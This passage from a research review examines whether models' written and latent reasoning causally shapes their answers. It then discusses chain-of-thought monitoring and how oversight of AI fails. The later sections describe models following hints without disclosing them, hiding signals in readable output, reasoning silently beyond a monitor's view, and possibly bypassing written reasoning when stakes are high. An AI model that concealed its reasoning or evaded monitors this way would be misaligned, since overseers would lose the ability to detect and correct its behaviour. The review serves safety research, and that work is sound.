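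Zhao and colleagues also tested the scores by deleting steps and asking for the answer again. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. The model could therefore answer without reading the low-scoring steps, but this doesn't show that it could have written the remaining steps without them. A further experiment, which trained a 30-billion-parameter model on shortened reasoning, comes closer to showing that. The model kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH while its average reasoning length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a reduction of one third, not 66% as they describe it.

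### Changing a step without changing its text

Editing a step in a model's written reasoning leaves a visible inconsistency, and the model may change its answer because it rereads the altered text. To avoid this, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the model's internal activity at a step without changing the text. Their problems consisted of made-up facts of the form "The r of X is Y", with nonsense names that could not have appeared in the training data. To answer, a model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reached at each step.

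For each step they prepared a second version of the problem in which one fact led to a different name. The facts also determined what the final answer would be if the model continued from that name. The test had three stages:

1. Run the model on the second version and record its internal activity where it writes the different name.
2. Run it on the original version up to the end of the same step, and substitute the recorded activity at one layer of the network.
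3. Let the model finish, and check whether it gives the answer that the different name implies.

The researchers counted an answer as depending on a step only if editing that step changed the answer to the predicted one, as in the example of the edited message about boxes. They included only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly and in the required format.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
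|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Load-bearing steps, by changing internal activity | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Load-bearing steps, by editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Internal result for chains of two facts | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Internal result for chains of six facts | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

The controls support the main result for Qwen3-4B. Inserting the same activity at a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and inserting it after the model had answered never did. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and disappeared by layer 20 of 36, apparently because the model had finished reading the name by then.

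Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on a step. They applied a text-editing test and an internal test to the same steps in Qwen3-4B. Of these steps, 111 passed only the text test and 14 passed only the internal one, a net gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points on the shortest chains, where the model's reasoning might look most trustworthy, and 6.6 points on the longest.

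Part of this gap may come from the internal method. Replacing activity at one layer leaves the original name in the text and in the layers below, where the model can still use it. Even replacing the activity for the underlying fact in the problem produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, compared with 88.2% for text editing. The true share of steps that the answer depends on could therefore be higher than 76.9%.

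The test also covered only synthetic lookup problems, in which the model needs each name it writes for the next lookup. The effects of steps in a mathematical proof or a plan for a computer program are harder to predict. The decline in Qwen3-1.7B is a reason not to assume that longer reasoning depends more on its steps, but two small models from one family can't establish a trend with model size.

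Their result on model size seems to contradict Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on their reasoning. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A larger model can answer more exam questions directly, so it needs the written reasoning less. When a task uses nonsense names, the model can't rely on memory, and greater ability may help it carry each written result into the next step.

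Researchers need to change a model's internal activity, not just compare it with and without reasoning, to learn what affects the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that separates a model's activity into thousands of features, and treated each feature as a concept. They identified concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing randomly chosen ones. But cases with above-average overlap were only slightly more likely to show an above-average effect (54% instead of 50%). The study included only cases where reasoning had not changed the answer, and in those cases it is hardest to tell what the reasoning contributed.

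### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models do part of their reasoning without words. In latent reasoning, the model uses its internal vector from each step as the input to the next, for a fixed number of steps, and then answers in ordinary text. This can be faster than writing the reasoning out, but nobody can read the steps directly.

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) examined four systems that use such vectors to answer questions about images: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. The systems were trained to produce vectors that match a helper image, usually a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. After training, the researchers replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or skipped them altogether. For each system, on each of two collections of visual questions, at least one of these changes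 kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal.

As with the optimal constant, the least harmful replacement is the most informative. On another set of questions, for example, replacing the vectors with zeros cut the accuracy of one version of Monet from 76% to 41%, while skipping them raised it to 78%. Giving the systems vectors made from the true helper images hardly improved accuracy either, so the vectors' poor quality can't be the only reason the systems ignored them.

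Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. A close-up adds little to a picture that the model can already see, so the original picture serves as a bypass. To test this, they retrained LanteRn with the relevant part of the picture hidden. They also trained it on puzzles that required rotating a shape, with a helper image that showed the rotation. The table gives its accuracy:

| Vectors supplied | Ordinary pictures | Relevant part hidden | Shape rotation |
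|---|---|---|---|
| From the true helper image | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| None (trained with dummy tokens) | 79% | 59% | 34% |

The same design used the vectors when they contained information missing from the picture. But when the rotation model had to produce its own vectors, it scored only 33%, and those vectors were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next. Hidden reasoning can therefore fail in two ways at once: the answering step ignores good vectors on ordinary pictures, and the vectors the model generates carry almost no information, much like the codes in posterior collapse.

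Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, found the same two problems in an overlapping set of systems. Replacing every vector in Monet with one fixed vector changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.5 percentage points on three tests. They also trained a model on the same data, using written descriptions of the helper images instead of vectors. This model outscored Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two tests, so the helper images may have held useful information that the vectors did not carry.

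Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, compared two systems that learn compact versions of written solutions to mathematics problems. RoT uses continuous vectors, while DLR-SFT chooses codes from a fixed list. The table shows accuracy after different changes:

| Change to the vectors or codes | RoT | DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 53% |
| Taken from another problem | 42% | Unchanged |
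| Replaced with a constant | 43% | Unchanged |
| Randomised | 1% | 52% |
| Removed | 1% | 51% |

DLR-SFT answered without using its codes, even though the researchers could recover intermediate reasoning from them. Accuracy fell to 1% when they hid the question from the answering step. RoT did need its vectors, so a removal test alone would have made them look essential. But vectors from any problem were sufficient, and the researchers could not recover a chain of reasoning from them. The vectors seem to act as a general signal that lets the model answer. By the replacement definition, both the vectors and the codes have a trivial role.

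Wei and colleagues trace both failures to the training objective. If z stands for the vectors or codes, it has the form

loss = −log p(y | x, z) + λ · (mismatch between z and the written solution)

The second term can make z contain the solution without making the answering step use it. The first term rewards correct answers, but the model can produce them from the question x alone.

### Hidden steps that do affect the answer

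Aswal and colleagues found much larger effects on some tasks than on others. They trained small models based on GPT-2 to follow links in a graph or to solve arithmetic problems. Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning with hidden vectors during training, and CODI learns to compress written reasoning into them. As a control, the researchers trained a model with fixed extra tokens that do not pass a vector from step to step. They then removed the hidden steps or extra tokens from the finished models:

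| Model | Graph, intact | Graph, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed extra tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's drop from 35.7% to 7.7% isn't enough to show that the content of its vectors matters, since removal also badly hurt RoT's performance. Activation patching provides better evidence on arithmetic, where inserting the hidden vectors from another problem restored that problem's output better than inserting activations from any other position. This held in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. On the graph task, inserting the vectors restored none of the other problem's output.

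Even there, the vectors had some influence. Coconut changed its answers more often when the researchers strongly amplified the directions to which the loss was most sensitive than when they amplified random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that dependence on hidden steps is a matter of degree. They also suggest that a model may have other ways of computing the answer that it uses when the hidden steps are missing.

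*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for hidden reasoning, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. It reports that the vectors resemble the internal states of written reasoning and that small, targeted edits to an early vector changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing the whole sequence with one from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% when written reasoning was replaced in the same way.

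The targeted edits pushed the vector in a direction chosen to make the correct answer more likely. They show that the answering step can respond to the vectors, which is useful for steering the model, but not that it normally gets the solution from them. Chang and colleagues see the transplants as evidence that the vectors carry a reusable plan, because 48.3% of them moved the model toward the donor's answer. This evidence is weak, because so few answers changed and the figure is so close to half.

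### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A hidden step adds little when the model can easily get the answer from the question itself, as with the visual systems trained on close-ups. On the graph task, the control with fixed extra tokens did almost as well as Coconut, so passing vectors between steps was nearly unnecessary. On arithmetic, where the content of the vectors mattered, the control did clearly worse than Coconut.

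A mismatch between training and testing can make hidden steps look even less useful. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models on logic problems, then swapped reasoning between questions from MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects. In one model, the swap changed accuracy from 60.9% to 61.0% with Coconut's vectors and from 62.8% to 43.4% with written reasoning. Vectors trained to support logic may help little with a history question, so this result is weaker evidence of how the models would use them on logic problems.

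The flip rate in that experiment also shows some influence that can't be seen in accuracy, since swapping the vectors changed 17.9% of the model's answers. Written reasoning had a much larger effect, changing 52.8%. Pretraining may explain the difference, since a language model learns from ordinary text that later words should fit earlier ones. The new vectors were not part of pretraining, so the model has to learn to use them from whatever its later training rewards.

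The training schedule also matters. The version of Coconut with mixed stages did better on arithmetic after the researchers removed its hidden steps, possibly because its training kept returning to stages with more written reasoning and so preserved another way to solve the problems. Ordinary Coconut moved on from those stages and lost most of its accuracy without its hidden steps.

If the bypass is the cause, closing it during training should help. Wei and colleagues train the hidden vectors with a reader that must produce the answer from them without seeing the question. They also train the vectors so that a fixed decoder can recover the written solution from them. On a set of grade-school math problems, their system scored 63.8%, compared with 37.8% for RoT with the same number of vectors. This is good evidence that the vectors became more useful. To show that the answer follows the recovered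 solution step by step, one would have to change a single step in the vectors and get the answer that the change implies, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with written names.

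## What follows for systems split into monitored and unmonitored parts?

Some AI developers use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. The written reasoning is the monitored part of the system, and the model's internal activity is the unmonitored part. A concept model with a side channel has the same split, except that the overseer reads concepts instead of reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

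Reading one part is enough to supervise the whole system only if four premises hold:

1. The overseer can read that part.
2. The result depends on it.
3. The result depends on it through the meaning that the overseer reads.
4. If something were wrong, the overseer would recognise it there.

### Which premise fails?

The three forms of triviality break different premises:

| State of the readable part | Example | Premise that fails |
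|---|---|---|
| Silent | A speaker sends nearly the same message whatever rule it has seen | 2 |
| Ignored | A model writes out steps after settling on its answer, and changing them makes no difference | 2 |
| Carries a hidden signal | A selector picks a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones | 3 |

A silent part is the easiest to notice, because the overseer sees much the same content for very different inputs. An ignored part is harder to notice, since its text can be fluent, relevant and even correct. A hidden signal is harder still, because replacing the part does change the result.

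The other two premises can fail without any part becoming trivial. Premise 1 fails if a model reasons in vectors instead of words. Premise 4 fails if the readable content misleads its reader, as the "sneaky" solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment misled human judges.

### Decisions the readable part can't explain

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions to approve or reject a request. Researchers leave the readable channel unchanged, replace the content of the unreadable channel with a constant, and find that 400 decisions change. In those 400 cases, the same readable content accompanied both an approval and a rejection. Even someone who understood the readable channel perfectly couldn't fully explain these decisions, because they also depended on the unreadable channel. That person might still guess many of them correctly, since the two channels often carry related information.

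The 600 unchanged decisions don't prove that the readable channel caused them. Either channel alone might have been enough to produce them, or the system might have fallen back on a default. For example, if the system originally approved 600 of the 1,000 requests and now approves all of them, exactly 600 decisions stay the same even if the readable channel contributes nothing. To find out, the researchers would have to change the readable content as well and check whether the decisions follow its new meaning.

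The figure of 40% may also be too high if the researchers chose a poor constant.

### Reasoning that a task requires

The main argument for premise 2 in language models comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations. They argue that a model's reasoning may be visible either because the model needs to write it down to complete the task or because it tends to do so anyway. They consider the second reason useful but less reliable.

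Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. As a rough illustration, a model with 60 layers can carry out about 60 steps in a row without writing anything, and up to 6,000 if it writes 100 tokens. When a task needs a longer chain of steps than the layers allow, the model must use the text as working memory.

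This argument supports premise 2 but not premise 3, because a model could in principle give the words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues answer that training on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use language as people do. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand that text by default. They caution that some relevant reasoning may stay out of the text, and that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

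The evidence on necessity is encouraging for the models tested so far. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, extended an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues to eleven models. They chose difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly, then added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. A simple hint named the option, while a complex one gave a calculation that led to it. They counted how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint.

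With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models but was still 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint. The result fits the necessity argument, but Dhoot and colleagues point out that it could also arise if models are less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly, even if they could have worked it out silently.

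Which tasks need written reasoning also depends on the model. When a hint required multiplying large numbers, writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at decoding the hint by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A developer therefore can't assume that if one model needs written reasoning for a task, another will too.

### Necessary reasoning that leaves something out

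A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still omit something that shaped the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one fact at a time and computed

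minimum share influenced = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) / success rate with the fact

If a model succeeds in 50% of attempts when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the successes. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the actual minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The model almost never used either fact openly in its reasoning.

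The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the model's answer mostly through the reasoning process itself, not through a silent adjustment after the model had done the difficult work in writing. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking reasoning written without either fact, finding the point where the model had settled on an answer, and inserting one only there. Inserting it that late produced about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

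The first three premises may hold in such a case. The text can lead to the diagnosis through its ordinary meaning, while the patient's sex affects which text the model writes, much as an unselected word can affect a selector's choice. Premise 4 fails because the overseer has nothing to recognise. The study covers harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and a model that listed every fact as influential would get a perfect score. But the study still gives good reason not to treat necessity as proof that the text is complete.

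Bürger and colleagues suggest a stronger condition under which monitoring may work. If a model has to devote many consecutive steps mainly to what the overseer is looking for, such as planning a deception, that activity should be more likely to appear in the text. They haven't tested this.

### The unmonitored part is getting stronger

Fewer tasks require written reasoning as models learn to do more without it. On December 2, 2026, AISI published tests measuring how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

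OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning. It also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times. In the 60-layer illustration, four passes would allow 240 steps before the model had to write anything.

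Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was among the researchers who asked developers in 2025 to report such changes. The necessity argument still applies to these models, but only on harder tasks than before.

### Comparing the design choices

Designers can do several things to keep the readable part in use. Each has a different benefit and cost:

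| Design choice | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | The result has to go through the readable part | Lower accuracy if that part can't hold everything the task needs |
| Narrow or penalised bypass | Less reliance on the unreadable part with little loss of accuracy | A few important decisions can still depend on it |
| Training the readable part first or separately | It becomes useful before the other part takes over | The parts may fit together less well, or later training may undo the benefit |
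| Tasks too hard for the unmonitored part | The model needs its written reasoning | The limit rises as models improve |
| Repeated measurement | Developers can notice falling reliance during training | More computation, and no protection unless they act on the results |

Guide Labs' language models did worse without the residual that bypasses their concepts. A comparable design for written reasoning would remove the bypass by hiding the question from the step that gives the answer. This would secure premise 2, because the answer would have to depend on the text. It would leave premise 3 open, because the model could still work out the answer internally and then write a plausible derivation, or pass the answer on in code as a degenerate selector does.

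**A narrow or penalised bypass.** Debot and Marra's penalty worked on image models, and Guide Labs trained its language model to rely less on the residual. But an overseer may care most about very rare decisions, which these methods can miss. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, whether a given decision is harmful amounts to only about 0.011 bits of information on average, so even a very narrow channel could carry it. If the unreadable part determined every harmful decision and no others, fixing its content would leave 99.9% of decisions unchanged, so a penalty on average disagreement would be very small.

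Developers can also reward the readable part instead of penalising the bypass. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe training that rewards a language model's reasoning for having high mutual information with its output. The method doesn't need a monitor or labelled examples. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. In models without such damage, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. Mutual information could also rise if the reasoning conveyed the answer in a hidden code, so the better results with actual monitors are stronger evidence of monitorability than the higher training score.

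One option is to train the readable part first or separately. Language models already get a version of this, because they learn ordinary language from human text before reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers. But Korbak and colleagues warn that reasoning could drift away from readable language as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3 with simple hints. When the model followed a hint, it was most likely to say so after training on example solutions. Training on preferences between answers came next, and made it follow hints less often but also less likely to disclose the ones it followed. Reinforcement learning then reduced hint-following further without restoring the earlier rate of disclosure. These results come from only one family of models.

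Freezing the readable part would prevent such drift but could cost accuracy, as separate training did in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment.

Developers can seldom choose how difficult a harmful action will be, but they can test whether it is too hard for the unmonitored part of the system by checking whether the model can carry it out without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to establish this for dangerous capabilities. Dhoot and colleagues' results imply that developers would have to repeat such tests for every new model. A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different prompt might have worked.

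Several tools for measuring language models repeatedly already exist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a prompt that another language model can use, with little computing, to rate how legible the reasoning is and how much of the necessary content it covers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test sets that OpenAI uses and code for scoring the results. Tests that change the input and compare the answers need much more computing. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours on specialised processors, which limited them to fairly small models.

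Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish their results and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. But selecting models by any one score is risky. A developer who repeatedly keeps the version whose reasoning looks best to a monitor creates pressure toward reasoning that looks good, even without using the score as a reward. Some tests should therefore play no part in choosing a model.

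### One model to reason and another to write

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, proposed a different split, in which one model reasons and a second model reads the reasoning and writes the output that users see. Developers want outputs to be polite and acceptable. If a single model does both jobs, rewarding acceptable outputs also changes the weights that produce the reasoning, so the reasoning may start to look acceptable whatever the model is doing. With two models, developers can apply that reward to the writer alone.

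*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) tested the idea on language models and found that training on outputs alone also changed the reasoning. Splitting the models helped in some settings but reduced task performance in another.

Giving the reasoning model and the writer separate weights doesn't remove every influence on the reasoning. If the two share a reward, the reasoning model is still rewarded for thoughts that help the writer earn it, including thoughts that help the writer deceive. Because the two models are trained jointly, there is also the usual risk that one takes over. A writer that can solve the problem itself has little need to read the reasoning, and in Zhang and colleagues' planner and reasoner system, one language model nearly stopped contributing. The split protects the reasoning from one source of pressure, but developers still have to check premise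 2.

### The outlook for oversight

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines AI oversight more broadly, drawing on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. It concludes that current oversight depends on features of today's systems that are likely to erode unless developers act. These include written reasoning, models' limited ability to recognise tests, and the use of text to store memories and exchange messages.

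The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. For instance, if models reasoned in hidden vectors, premise 1 would fail and overseers would lose one of their best sources of information. Methods for reading internal activity are not yet good enough to make up for that loss. The experts disagreed about whether this kind of reasoning will replace written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, adds that developers don't routinely track many of the relevant features, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

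Taylor lists the main recommendations. Developers should say which features their safety claims depend on, measure those features repeatedly, and forecast whether they will last. They should keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training so that these can serve as an independent check. They should also preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible.

These were mostly expert judgements about the future, but later tests support them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked many of the same features in new models before release. They report that many of these features are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

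### An unused part can still be informative

One objection is that reasoning can be useful to a monitor without causing the answer, as long as it reveals what the model is doing. Someone who mutters while playing chess may give away a plan even if the muttering doesn't help them play. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that reasoning may contain enough information for practical monitoring even when it isn't a complete account. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote about a hint they could have decoded silently. For every combination of model and type of complex hint, the rate of following the hint without saying so was at most 30%.

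The objection is right about detection. Suppose 1% of a model's runs are harmful, the reasoning reveals 80% of those, and there are no false alarms. After a run in which the monitor finds nothing, the chance of harm is

0.01 · 0.2 / (0.01 · 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

The monitor has reduced the risk to about a fifth of what it was, whether or not the reasoning caused anything. If the reasoning revealed only 20% of harmful runs, the remaining risk would be 0.8%.

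It is unclear how long the 80% will last. If the model needs the text to do the task, it fails when it leaves out the relevant steps, so there is some pressure to keep them. If it tends to write the steps down but doesn't need them, a penalty on length or a change in the training data could remove them without affecting its answers. An alarm from an unused part is worth investigating, but as Korbak and colleagues point out, the absence of an alarm is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have reasoned without writing.

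### Accidents and intent

Another objection is that nearly all the cases of triviality are accidents of training. There is no intent to deceive when a decoder ignores its code or a selector marks positive reviews with full stops, so these cases are poor evidence that an advanced model will try to mislead an overseer.

That is a fair limit on what they show, but the four premises don't mention intent. If a decision comes from the unreadable channel, the readable one can't account for it, whatever the reason. Accidents also happen in the training of major language models, though they don't always do serious damage. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, which could have taught the models to make their reasoning look better. The company investigated and found substantial effects unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences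 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about risk from the incident.

Intent matters more for how far developers can trust their measurements. An accidental failure should appear in tests on ordinary inputs if the tests include enough relevant cases. A model trying to avoid detection could rely on its written reasoning during those tests and bypass it only when the stakes were high. In AISI's December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests didn't measure how often models do this without instructions.
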